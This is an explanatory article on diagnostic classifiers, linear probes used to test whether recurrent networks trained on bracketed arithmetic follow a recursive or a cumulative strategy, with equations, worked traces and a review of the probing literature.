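# Diagnostic classifiers: finding the strategies recurrent networks use on nested expressions

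## Recurrent networks, nested expressions and the idea of a diagnostic classifier

A diagnostic classifier is a small model that researchers train to read a hypothesised intermediate value out of a neural network's internal state at every step of the network's input. Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema, at the University of Amsterdam, introduced the method in *Diagnostic Classifiers* (2016) to study how networks work out nested sums such as ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), which equals -1. A recurrent network receives this sum as thirteen symbols, one at a time from left to right, and produces an answer after the last bracket. Some recurrent networks learn to do this fairly accurately, even for sums longer than any in their training data. The answer alone does not show what the network computed on the way, because different reasonable strategies lead to the same answer. Just after the 3, for instance,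 the network might hold -1, the value of the innermost bracket, or 6, the running total once the signs are worked out (5 - 2 + 3).

Interest in such sums comes from a long argument in linguistics and cognitive science over whether a network with no explicit symbols or rules can handle the way meaning is built up in language. The meaning of a phrase depends on its words and on how they combine, and phrases combine into larger phrases. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) recount in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* that even the simplest recurrent networks can in principle compute anything a computer can, and that researchers had built networks by hand that process small nested languages. But those constructions need unrealistically precise arithmetic, and they don't show that training would find such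 a solution.

### Simple and gated recurrent networks

A recurrent network carries a vector, its hidden state, from one input symbol to the next. At each step it computes a new hidden state from the current symbol and the old hidden state, using the same learned formula. In the arithmetic experiments, the hidden state consisted of 15 numbers, or units, and each input symbol was represented by a vector of two numbers, which were adjusted in training along with the rest of the network. After the final symbol, an output layer computes the network's answer as a weighted sum of the 15 units. Earlier symbols can therefore affect the answer only through the hidden state.

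The simple recurrent network (SRN), which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, has the plainest update:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for the current symbol, $h_{t-1}$ the old hidden state and $h_t$ the new one. Training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the constant vector $b$, and tanh squashes each unit to a value between -1 and 1. An SRN has no mechanism for copying a unit's value directly from one step to the next, so to preserve a number while reading five brackets, it has to recompute that number five times with the same equation. Hupkes (2020), in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, adds that during training the error signal that should link a late mistake to an early symbol fades quickly with distance, so SRNs often fail to learn long-range dependencies that they could in theory represent.

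Gated networks add learned switches that control what to keep and what to overwrite. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, devised for translation, has two gates for every unit:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$

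$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)$$

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The function σ gives values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The network first computes a candidate state, $\tilde{h}_t$. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. When the gate is near 0, the candidate depends only on the current symbol, and when it is near 1, the candidate is what an SRN would compute. The update gate $z_t$ then mixes the old state and the candidate, separately for each unit. Suppose a unit has the value 0.8 and its candidate value is -0.4. With an update gate of 0.9, the unit moves only to 0.68; with 0.1, it drops to -0.28. With a gate of exactly 1, it would keep its old value, an option an SRN lacks. The gates triple the number of weights, from 270 in a 15-unit SRN to 810 in a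 GRU of the same size.

Authors define the update gate in two opposite ways. In the equations above, as in the original ones, a value near 1 preserves the old state. Veldhoen and colleagues use the reverse convention, as does Hupkes's thesis. The thesis keeps a remark from the earlier article that a gate near 1 preserves a unit's previous value, although under its own equation such a gate would overwrite that value. The convention doesn't affect what a network can learn, but it reverses the meaning of the gate values in a plot.

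The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1997, is older and somewhat more complex than the GRU. It has three gates and carries a second vector, the memory cell, alongside the hidden state. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate sets how much new information is added, and the output gate sets how much of the memory passes to the hidden state. Because new information is added to the memory instead of passing through another squashing step, a unit can store a value for a long time by keeping its forget gate open and its input gate shut.

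*Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) compared the three designs on polyphonic music and raw speech. Both gated networks clearly outperformed plain tanh units, but the comparison could not establish which gated design was better. The gated networks also do better on nested sums.

### A language of sums

The sums are written in the arithmetic language, an artificial language that Veldhoen defined in a 2015 master's thesis. It has 25 symbols: the 21 integers from -10 to 10, plus, minus, and the two brackets. The number -3 is a single symbol, and nothing in the input links it to the minus operator. Any integer is an expression, and joining two expressions with an operator and enclosing the result in brackets makes a new one. Brackets are compulsory, so no expression is ambiguous. The meaning of an expression is the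 number it works out to.

Expressions are labelled by how many numbers they contain. L1 is the set of single integers, ( 5 + 3 ) belongs to L2, and the four-number sum at the start of this account belongs to L4. An L9 expression has nine numbers, eight operators and eight pairs of brackets, 33 symbols in all. A second letter marks expressions that branch fully to the left or right. In L9L, the left-branching set, all the opening brackets come at the start, as in the shorter example ( ( ( 3 - 1 ) + 5 ) - 4 ). In L9R, the right-branching set, all the closing brackets come at the end, as in ( 3 - ( 1 + ( 5 - 4 ) ) ). There are 21 expressions in L1, 882 in L2 and 74,088 in L3. Nine numbers can be bracketed in 1,430 ways, even before counting the choices of numbers and operators, so a network could memorise L2 but could hardly memorise L9.

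The brackets matter because the expressions include subtraction. With addition alone, a network could ignore every bracket and still get the right answer. The expressions ( 5 - ( 2 - 3 ) ) and ( ( 5 - 2 ) - 3 ) contain the same numbers and operators in the same order, yet the first equals 6 and the second equals 0. Veldhoen and colleagues attribute this difference to subtraction not being commutative, but strictly, the relevant property is that it is not associative.

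Researchers interested in language study sums partly because nobody can write down the meaning of an English sentence as a single number and check a network against it. Sentence representations are usually tested through a further task, such as judging whether a review is favourable, and Veldhoen and colleagues object that this hides the mechanism of combination they want to see. English also has ambiguity, irregular forms and idioms, which are hard to separate from its structure. Hupkes adds that a network that does well on English may have found a shortcut that has little to do with structure, and no one can list all the shortcuts English allows. If a network does badly, that shows only that this one network did not pick up the structure in this one case. Sums avoid most of these problems. They also let a researcher spell out in advance, symbol by symbol, how a solution might go, which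 is very hard to do for a sentence. However, findings about sums can only suggest what might be true of natural language.

### Looking at single units and gates

In 2016 the obvious way to find out what a recurrent network was doing was to look at its units. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) had done this in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code, and coloured the text by the activation of one LSTM memory cell at a time. One cell started high on each new line and decayed with every character, so it measured the length of the line. Others switched on inside quotation marks, or inside the condition of an if statement. One quotation cell stayed reliable over about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100.

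Karpathy and colleagues also measured how much of the time each gate was left-saturated (below 0.1) or right-saturated (above 0.9). Some forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time, which means that their cells kept what they had stored and only added to it.

Hupkes and colleagues examined the activations and gates of their best 15-unit GRU. They plotted every unit's activation while the network read three expressions, and labelled each symbol with the *mode*, which records whether the next number should be added or subtracted. Units 1 and 12 changed sharply whenever the mode went from plus to minus, but the output layer gave unit 12 almost no weight. The last unit seemed to respond to minus signs but apparently did other things too, and unit 10 could have been marking the stretch of the expression that a minus applies to. The gates were no easier to interpret. Most update gates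 saturated at one end only. Some units acted as memory much of the time, and a few did so increasingly as the expressions grew longer. Several reset gates were often shut, so their units depended on the current symbol.

Some of these clues turned out to be good, but three expressions cannot establish that a unit tracks the mode, and nobody can inspect thousands of such plots by eye. A more basic problem is that the technique finds only information held in a single unit. If one unit held the running total plus the depth of the brackets, and another held the depth, neither would look like a running total on a plot, though subtracting the second from the first would give it exactly. With 15 units there are 105 pairs to consider, as well as all the larger combinations.

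The same researchers found a recursive network easier to analyse. Such a network combines two numbers and an operator at a time, in an order imposed on it by the brackets. Theirs used two-dimensional vectors, so they could draw every operation and explain it geometrically. Unlike with the GRU, they already knew the steps and only had to find out how the network carried them out.

The most informative plot had the mode printed next to it. The activations made sense once there was a hypothesis to compare them with.

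### The diagnostic classifier

A diagnostic classifier tests the hypothesis that a trained recurrent network computes a particular variable as it processes an expression. A researcher first writes down the value the variable should have after each symbol. They then run the network over many expressions, with its weights frozen, and train a second, small model to predict those values from the hidden states alone. Accurate predictions on new expressions support the hypothesis, and poor ones count against it.

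Veldhoen and colleagues used a linear model, which predicts the variable as a weighted sum of the 15 units plus a constant. They wanted to read out information already present in the units, and a more powerful model might do part of the computing itself. A weighted sum can pick up a value that is spread over several units, like the imaginary running total above, and it can be scored on any number of generated expressions. For ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), one classifier's target after the 3 would be -1, and another's would be 6. The target that the hidden states predict better over thousands of expressions is the better guess at what the network holds.

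Veldhoen and colleagues describe these as hypotheses on the "algorithmic level", a term from the vision scientist David Marr. In a 1982 book, Marr argued that one can explain an information-processing system by stating what it computes and why, by describing the representations and procedure it uses, or by describing the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. For the arithmetic network, the computation is the mapping from expressions to numbers, and test error measures how closely the network matches it. The weights and activations correspond to the machinery, which plots of single units describe. Neither test error nor these plots show which procedure the network uses. A diagnostic classifier can test a proposed procedure if someone can translate it into a target value for every step.

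During 2016, several groups arrived at versions of the same idea, which was to train one model on the internal states of another. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea in language research to two 2015 studies of word vectors. The name "probe", now the general term, appears in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, in which Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and compared these probes to thermometers placed at different points. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block. The probes predicted the same labels as the network, so they measured how well the final answer could be predicted from each layer and did not test for any particular intermediate quantity.

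Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested for particular properties, but only in the finished vector for a whole sentence. They trained classifiers to recover the sentence's length, its words and their order. A sentence vector made by averaging word vectors contains no information about order as such, yet a classifier could tell from it which of two words came first 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Adi and colleagues suggest the reason is that some English words tend to come before others. This matters for the choice of an artificial language, because sums of random numbers have far fewer such regularities.

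The experiment most similar to diagnostic classification is in *From phonemes to images* (Gelderloos and Chrupała, 2016). A stacked GRU read image captions as unbroken strings of speech sounds and learned to predict features of the image. Gelderloos and Chrupała then trained logistic regressions on the hidden states at every time step to detect whether a word ended there. Accuracy was 88 per cent on the bottom layer and 82 per cent on the top one, compared with 71 per cent for always answering "no". Veldhoen and colleagues added a new kind of target, the running total. A word boundary is a property of the input, whereas a running total exists only if something computes it, and different procedures imply different totals at the same symbol.

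That addition also made the conclusions more ambitious. Belinkov observes that most early studies took a good score to mean that information was present, or easy to extract, while the arithmetic work took it to indicate *how* a network achieves its behaviour. This stronger reading assumes that the network uses what the classifier finds, an assumption that Belinkov says early work largely took for granted.

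According to Hupkes, the three researchers came up with the name "diagnostic classifier" in a brainstorming session. They presented the method in Barcelona on 9 December 2016, at a workshop on combining neural and symbolic approaches at the machine-learning conference NIPS. The workshop paper calls the running-total procedure "incremental"; the extended version, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018, renames it "cumulative". Hupkes's 2020 doctoral thesis returns to the same sums, adds LSTMs and a closer study of how the networks handle minus signs, and then applies diagnostic classifiers to networks trained on English text.

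## Turning candidate strategies into step-by-step predictions

A diagnostic classifier needs a value to predict after every symbol, so a candidate strategy must be specified fully enough to supply one. Veldhoen and colleagues specified two such strategies. The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and keeps unfinished results on a stack, a list where the last item in is the first one out. The cumulative strategy adds each number to a running total, or subtracts it, as soon as the number arrives.

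### The procedures

Both procedures store a number called the result and a sign called the mode. In the pseudocode below, which follows the 2018 version, `apply(mode, a, b)` returns a + b or a - b, depending on the mode. Pushing a value puts it on top of a stack, and popping it takes it off.

The recursive strategy:

```
start      result = 0, mode = +, both stacks empty
"("        push result and mode, then set result = 0, mode = +
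")"        pop mode and earlier_result
           result = apply(mode, earlier_result, result)
"+"        mode = +
"-"        mode = -
number n   result = apply(mode, result, n)
```

The cumulative strategy:

```
start      result = 0, mode = +, stack empty
"("        push mode
")"        pop mode
"+"        leave mode as it is
"-"        reverse mode
number n   result = apply(mode, result, n)
```

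At an opening bracket, the recursive strategy saves its result so far and the operator that will join the new bracket to it, then starts again from zero. At the closing bracket, it retrieves both and uses the operator to combine the saved result with the bracket's result. The cumulative strategy saves only modes, not numbers. A minus reverses its mode because subtracting something inside a subtracted bracket adds it to the total. This rule depends on the compulsory brackets, which allow only one operator per bracket. In an unbracketed 5 - 2 - 3, the second minus would turn the mode back to plus, and the strategy would return 6 instead of 0.

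The recursive pseudocode in the 2016 workshop paper contains a mistake. At an opening bracket it resets the result to zero but leaves the mode unchanged, so a minus in front of a bracket applies to the first number inside it and again when the bracket closes. For ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), the pseudocode returns -7 instead of -1. Hupkes and colleagues fix this by also resetting the mode.

A third procedure, useful as a baseline, reads from left to right, ignores brackets and applies the most recent operator. This is in effect the recursive strategy without its two bracket rules. A network that had learned nothing about structure might behave this way, and it would still do well on some sums.

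### One sum, thirteen steps

The table shows what each procedure has stored after reading each symbol of ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ). The top of each stack is on the right.

| Step | Symbol | Recursive result | Recursive mode | Result stack | Recursive mode stack | Cumulative result | Cumulative mode | Cumulative mode stack | Baseline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 0 | + | 0 | + | 0 | + | + | 0 |
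| 2 | 5 | 5 | + | 0 | + | 5 | + | + | 5 |
| 3 | − | 5 | − | 0 | + | 5 | − | + | 5 |
| 4 | ( | 0 | + | 0, 5 | +, − | 5 | − | +, − | 5 |
| 5 | ( | 0 | + | 0, 5, 0 | +, −, + | 5 | − | +, −, − | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | + | 0, 5, 0 | +, −, + | 3 | − | +, −, − | 3 |
| 7 | − | 2 | − | 0, 5, 0 | +, −, + | 3 | + | +, −, − | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | −1 | − | 0, 5, 0 | +, −, + | 6 | + | +, −, − | 0 |
| 9 | ) | −1 | + | 0, 5 | +, − | 6 | − | +, − | 0 |
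| 10 | + | −1 | + | 0, 5 | +, − | 6 | − | +, − | 0 |
| 11 | 7 | 6 | + | 0, 5 | +, − | −1 | − | +, − | 7 |
| 12 | ) | −1 | − | 0 | + | −1 | − | + | 7 |
| 13 | ) | −1 | + | empty | empty | −1 | + | empty | 7 |

The recursive and cumulative results agree on five steps and differ on the eight from the second opening bracket to the 7. The modes differ on the same eight steps. The baseline matches the cumulative result until it reaches the 3, which it subtracts because the last operator was a minus. It ends on 7 (5 - 2 - 3 + 7) instead of the correct answer, -1.

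Veldhoen and colleagues turned three of these columns, the two results and the cumulative mode, into target sequences. The stacks are harder to use because their length varies and a linear classifier predicts one number at a time. They still matter because both strategies require a network to remember earlier operators. Hupkes and colleagues illustrate this with ( 8 - ( ( 5 - 7 ) - 2 ) ) and ( 8 + ( ( 5 - 7 ) - 2 ) ), which differ only in their first operator. The final 2 counts as +2 in the first expression and -2 in the second.

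Only the recursive strategy also has to remember earlier numbers. In a right-branching expression with nine numbers, a network using it must store seven unfinished results in its 15 units by the time the last bracket opens. The cumulative strategy requires storing one total and a few signs. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that noise in memory and deep nesting should affect the two strategies differently, and that different structures should be difficult for each.

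### Which expressions can tell the strategies apart

On a fully left-branching expression, such as ( ( ( 3 - 1 ) + 5 ) - 4 ), all three procedures produce the results 3, 2, 7 and 3 in the same order. All the opening brackets come before the first number, so the recursive strategy pushes only zeros and plus signs, and each closing bracket adds the value of the finished bracket to zero. The cumulative strategy pops a plus at every closing bracket, so a minus affects only the next number. The baseline applies each minus in the same way, but without a stack. The recursive and cumulative modes also match at every step. Classifiers trained on these expressions to predict the two strategies would therefore receive identical data, and their scores could not distinguish the strategies.

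Three short expressions show what it takes to separate the candidates. The values are those each procedure holds just after the last number.

| Expression | Recursive | Cumulative | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( ( 5 − 2 ) − 3 ) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ( 5 + ( 2 − 3 ) ) | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| ( 5 − ( 2 − 3 ) ) | −1 | 6 | 0 |

The recursive and cumulative results differ when a bracket opens after an operator, unless the running total is zero, because the recursive strategy restarts from zero and the cumulative strategy keeps its total. The baseline differs from the cumulative strategy only if a minus comes directly before an opening bracket. It then gives the wrong sign to at least the second number in the bracket. Without such a minus, every number's sign is the operator before it, so the baseline gets the right answer.

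Short expressions are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned what brackets do, because it could do quite well on sums of three or four numbers without learning this. If every way of bracketing is equally likely, half the expressions in L3 are fully left-branching, compared with one in five in L4 and one in 1,430 in L9. If plus and minus are also equally likely, the baseline gets every sign right in all of the expressions in L2, 75 per cent of those in L3, 55 per cent in L4 and 11 per cent in L9.

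*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of a test in which most inputs don't distinguish a good model from a bad one. The test counts legal moves in a game where two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. On a board with 1,000 rows, columns are hardly ever full, so a model that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. It would appear to have nearly mastered the game, even though it has no information about the board.

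Correlation roughly measures how much two target sequences overlap. Over the thirteen steps of the traced sum, the recursive and cumulative results have a correlation of about -0.08, so a classifier could not do well on both by finding a single quantity. The correlation is about 0.19 for ( 3 + ( 4 - ( 5 + ( 1 + -3 ) ) ) ), a right-branching example from Hupkes, and 1 for any left-branching expression. When a score is averaged over a test set that mixes these cases, some of one strategy's apparent success may come from steps where the other predicts the same value.

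### Why any successful network must retain the running total

Suppose a network gets every expression right. If we stop it after `( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3` and then feed it `) + 0 ) )`, it has read `( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 0 ) )` and answers 6, the running total at the point where we stopped it. We can do this at any point in an expression by supplying a 0 for each missing number and a plus for each missing operator, and closing the brackets. The zeros leave the total unchanged whether they are added or subtracted, so the answer is always the running total.

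After the interruption, the network had only its hidden state and the added symbols to work with, and those symbols contained no information about the 5, the 2 or the 3. So the hidden state must determine the running total, given which brackets are open and what each one still lacks, which anyone can read from the input. The completed expression is never longer than the one the network was originally reading, so the argument doesn't require it to handle unusually long sums. A real network's answers are slightly off, and the total recovered this way is as accurate as those answers.

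Using 1 instead of 0 gives 5, one less than before, which shows that the next number would be subtracted, so the mode must be recoverable too.

None of this depends on the strategy. A network that followed the recursive strategy perfectly would pass the same test, since its stacks contain everything needed to work out the total. If $r$ is the current bracket's value, $p_1, \dots, p_d$ are the results waiting on the stack, and $m_1, \dots, m_d$ are the stored modes, written as +1 or -1, then the running total is

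$$T = p_1 + m_1\bigl(p_2 + m_2(\cdots(p_d + m_d\, r)\cdots)\bigr)$$

After the 3 in the traced sum, this gives 0 + (5 - (0 + (-1))) = 6. Finding the running total *somewhere* in the hidden state is therefore weak evidence for the cumulative strategy, because it mostly confirms that the network can do the sums, which was already clear from its answers.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make a similar argument about BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, though they may make it easier to use. On this view, the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues also doubt that probing for linguistic properties is well founded. Applied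 to sums, their argument goes further than the one about zeros. If no two partial expressions lead to the same hidden state, a sufficiently powerful probe could recover the running total, the value of every bracket and the whole input so far.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion drawn from it. An encrypted document and its plain text contain the same information about the document's topic, but the plain text is more useful because the reader has less work to do to find the topic. They therefore measure only the information that a chosen family of probes can extract, and treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores a property. For the arithmetic networks, the hypothesis is that a weighted sum of the 15 units gives the running total.

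### Why the linear form matters

A network can answer correctly even if its running total is not linearly decodable in the middle of an expression. It still applies several non-linear updates as it reads + 0 and the closing brackets, and those updates could do much of the decoding. After the last symbol, a linear classifier is bound to succeed if the network is accurate, because the output layer is itself a weighted sum of the units. Both strategies also predict the same value at that step, so it provides no evidence for one over the other.

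The formula for $T$ shows why a linear classifier would probably fail to read the running total from a recursive network partway through an expression. The bracket value $r$ is added or subtracted depending on the product of all the stored modes. If a network keeps the bracket value, the waiting results and the modes in separate units, the classifier would have to add the 2 after `( 5 + ( 2` and subtract it after `( 5 - ( 2`, which no fixed set of weights can do. A running total that a linear classifier can read accurately throughout the expression is therefore much better evidence for the cumulative strategy than one that only a more powerful model can recover.

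If a network uses the recursive strategy, the value of the current bracket should be readable from its hidden state. A cumulative network doesn't need that value. If the running total can be read but the bracket value can't, that is evidence against the plain recursive strategy. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) point out in *Probing artificial neural networks* that if one set of variables determines another, an unlimited probe cannot help to choose between them. That is the case here, because the recursive strategy's stacks determine the running total, although the running total does not determine the bracket values.

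### Partial expressions that the task treats alike

The clearest case is a pair of unfinished expressions, `( 5 - ( 2` and `( 9 - ( 6`. Under the cumulative strategy, both give a running total of 3, a mode of minus, and a mode stack holding a plus and a minus, so their states are identical. Under the recursive strategy, the current value is 2 for the first expression, with 5 on the stack, and 6 for the second, with 9 on the stack. This difference never affects the answer. Continuing either expression with `+ 4 ) )` gives -1, and continuing either with `- 4 ) )` gives 7.

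Formal language theorists call this relation Nerode equivalence. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), a study of automata and recurrent networks, defines two strings as Nerode-equivalent if no continuation makes one of them grammatical and not the other. For sums, the corresponding condition is that every continuation gives both strings the same value. The original relation underlies a theorem about machines with finitely many states. That theorem doesn't cover unlimited sums, because their totals and nesting can grow without end, but the definition still identifies which differences between strings a network can safely discard.

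Vafa and colleagues built two tests on the idea that a model should accept the same continuations after two inputs that lead to the same situation, and different sets of continuations after inputs that lead to different situations. They trained transformers, which, unlike recurrent networks, do not carry a single hidden state along the sequence, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models proposed a legal turn almost every time, and probes could apparently read the taxi's location from their internal states. But the models often failed the new tests, and the street map reconstructed from their answers contained impossible streets. Their route planning also broke down when Vafa and colleagues introduced detours. Finding the right variable with a probe therefore does not show that a network treats equivalent inputs alike.

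Comparing hidden states after such pairs would be a natural test for the arithmetic networks. The pair above ends in different numbers, though, and a hidden state may well encode the number just read, which here equals the bracket value. Adding + 1 to both expressions removes that problem. After ( 5 - ( 2 + 1 and ( 9 - ( 6 + 1, the running total is 2 and the last two symbols are the same, but the bracket values are 3 and 7. A purely cumulative network would be in the same state after both. A classifier that could tell the 3 from the 7 would show that the network had kept information the task no longer needs.

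This would also reveal a hybrid strategy that the two linear tests miss. A network could keep its brackets separate, as in the recursive strategy, but store each value with its final sign already attached. The running total would then be the sum of the stored values, so a linear classifier could easily decode it, but not the unsigned bracket value. The hybrid would therefore look cumulative on both tests. But its stored values would still differ across the pair, with -3 and 5 after one member and -7 and 9 after the other.

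A positive result would also need careful interpretation. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes recovered a property from networks whose training task did not require them to represent it. Similarly, a network might retain bracket values that it doesn't use to compute its answer.

### Choosing hypotheses that make different predictions

It helps to write down what each candidate strategy predicts before measuring anything. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) do this for transformers that have to work out the order of objects after a series of shuffles. They give pseudocode for four algorithms and derive the pattern that probes should find in each. If a network applies the shuffles one at a time, the share of positions at which a probe can read the current order should rise linearly from layer to layer. If it combines neighbouring shuffles into ever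 larger groups, the share should double with each layer.

Two of Li and colleagues' four algorithms predict the same curve for that probe. Both combine shuffles in progressively larger groups, but one first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even (its parity). To tell the algorithms apart, they added a second probe for parity, which should reach full accuracy at a fixed early layer under only one of them. When two strategies predict the same result for one variable, researchers can probe another for which the predictions differ. In the arithmetic task, the bracket value is such a variable.

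The score should also be based on cases where the candidate strategies make different predictions. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested two hypotheses about how language models keep track of the contents of seven boxes as objects go in and out. A model might update all the boxes as it reads, or it might gather the contents of a single box once it is asked about that box. Their probes covered 100 possible objects, nearly all of which were in no box, so a probe could score well by always answering "absent". Tang and colleagues therefore also reported accuracy for just the objects mentioned in the text. On that measure, probes for the location of every object stayed below 0.3 in the model CodeLlama-13B, where guessing gives about 0.12. Probes for the contents of the box in question came close to 0.9, against 0.5 for guessing.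 The equivalent for sums would be to leave out left-branching expressions and any steps where both strategies predict the same number.

If a researcher can't remove the overlap, they can measure how much the network's state adds beyond the rival variable. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the rival variable alone and another on that variable together with the network's state, then subtract the first score from the second. On ELMo, a language model with two LSTM-based layers, this halved the apparent gap between the layers in information about parts of speech, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. For sums, the first probe would predict the bracket value from the running total, and the second would also receive the hidden state as input, so any improvement could not come from the total. Ivanova and colleagues recommend predicting in the reverse direction, from each set of candidate variables to the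 network's activations. This helps because two variables may be equally easy to read out even though one accounts for much more of the units' activity.

A target is less useful if the current symbol or the final answer reveals it. Pimentel and colleagues found that BERT's vectors held more information about parts of speech than a control that ignored context in only five of eleven languages, because most words have one usual part of speech. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) uses a better target, the intermediate results of sums without brackets. In 2 + 3 * 3, a model that multiplies first should hold 9 before it reaches 11, while one that works from left to right would hold 5. The search for such values covered 4,401 prompts that the model had answered correctly. A prompt like 0 + 3 * 3 would not help, because the product is also the answer.

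Candidate strategies may make clearly different predictions and still all be wrong. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for the algorithm that starts with odd and even, yet some of their networks learned it, and they found no evidence for either the one-at-a-time algorithm or a fully parallel one. If researchers had compared only those two, the higher-scoring algorithm would have been one that no network used. It therefore helps to check where the better of two classifiers goes wrong as well as how often, since errors that cluster in one kind of expression can suggest the next strategy to test. In the arithmetic work, researchers refined the cumulative strategy's handling of minus signs this way.

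## Training the networks: gated against simple

Hupkes and colleagues measured how well their networks generalised before analysing any hidden states. A strategy is a procedure that covers expressions of every shape and length, so they needed to look for one in networks that got new expressions right. A network that had memorised its training data would have no such procedure. If a classifier failed to find the running total in its hidden states, that wouldn't be evidence against the cumulative strategy, because the network might not follow any strategy. The argument that a network must retain the running total also doesn't apply to such a network, since it assumes accurate answers.

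### The training data and the tests

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 SRNs and 20 GRUs, and Hupkes's thesis adds 20 LSTMs. All of them had 15 hidden units and represented each symbol as a vector of two numbers. Each network started from its own random weights and trained on its own random sample of 15,000 expressions, 3,000 each from L1, L2, L4, L5 and L7. The Adam optimiser adjusted all the weights to reduce the squared difference between the linear output layer's answer and the correct one, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 24 expressions. The networks got no feedback on intermediate results or on how the brackets grouped the numbers, so they could learn about brackets only from errors in the final answer.

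The test sets ran from L1 to L9. Scores on L1 and L2 are weak evidence of generalisation, since 3,000 random draws from the 882 expressions in L2 would include about 97 per cent of them. L4 has about 7.8 million expressions, so nearly everything in its test set was new. The training data contained nothing from L3, L6, L8 or L9. L3 and L6 fall between lengths that the networks had seen, while L8 and L9 are longer than any of them. Expressions in L7, the longest training length, have 25 symbols, and those in L9 have 33. The answers hardly get bigger, with a standard deviation of about 16 in L7 and 18 in L9, so the L9 test mostly measures whether a network can handle longer structures, not larger numbers.

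The bracket-ignoring baseline would get every sign right in about 63 per cent of the training expressions, if every way of bracketing is equally likely, because so many of them are short. It fails more often on longer expressions, and squared error weights those failures heavily because a wrong sign on a 10 makes the answer wrong by 20.

### How well the networks generalised

Three of the 20 SRNs had a high error even on L3. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that these three had learned nothing about structure, and left them out of the SRN average in their plots. For comparison, a network that always answered 0 would have a mean squared error of 110 on L3, and the bracket-ignoring baseline about 37. The other 17 SRNs did better but still had high errors. In Hupkes's thesis, even the best SRN was much less accurate than the average gated network.

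Most of the GRUs generalised well, with an error that rose slowly as the expressions got longer. The LSTMs followed the same pattern. The error would rise even if a network handled every number equally well, because small errors add up. If each number contributed an independent error of the same size, the mean squared error on L9 would be three times that on L3. Better evidence that the gated networks generalised is that their error did not jump at lengths missing from the training data, whereas the SRNs' error did. What the SRNs learned seems to have been tied to the lengths they had seen.

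The GRUs performed much worse on fully right-branching expressions than on fully left-branching ones. In a right-branching expression, a minus reverses the sign of every number that follows, so a single mistake can make the rest of the sum wrong. The baseline never fails on left-branching expressions but gets all the signs right in only one L9R expression in 128. Low error on L9L is therefore no evidence that a network has learned what brackets do. The mixed L9 set is a much better test because the baseline usually fails there.

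### Three verdicts on the simple networks

The published accounts disagree about what the 17 better SRNs learned. In the 2018 journal article, Hupkes and colleagues say it is unclear how far these networks had found solutions that take account of structure. In a conference summary from the same year, Hupkes and colleagues write in the abstract that simple recurrent networks "cannot find a generalising solution", and they repeat the claim in the conclusion, although the results section still uses the word "unclear". In the 2020 thesis, Hupkes writes that the SRNs may have learned something, but that the experiments did not show what.

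None of the three publications reports diagnostic classifier results for an SRN, so the comparison between gated and simple networks is based only on their behaviour. An SRN might follow the cumulative strategy badly, ignore some of the brackets, or do something nobody has thought of, and its errors alone can't show which.

The thesis's conclusion is the most defensible. "Cannot" is too strong a conclusion from the failure of 20 networks of one size under one training regime. The comparison also matched the networks by number of units rather than weights. An SRN would need 27 units to have as many weights as a 15-unit GRU, and the experiment included no SRNs of that size.

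### A network that receives the tree

The recursive network that Hupkes and colleagues found easier to analyse, the TreeRNN, receives the structure of the expression along with its symbols. It uses the vector for each finished bracket as a part of the next bracket out, and every combination follows the same formula:

$$p = \tanh(W_L x_L + W_M x_M + W_R x_R + b)$$

Here $x_L$, $x_M$ and $x_R$ are the vectors for the left part, the operator and the right part. Each vector has two numbers and each matrix is two by two, so the formula has only 14 learned values.

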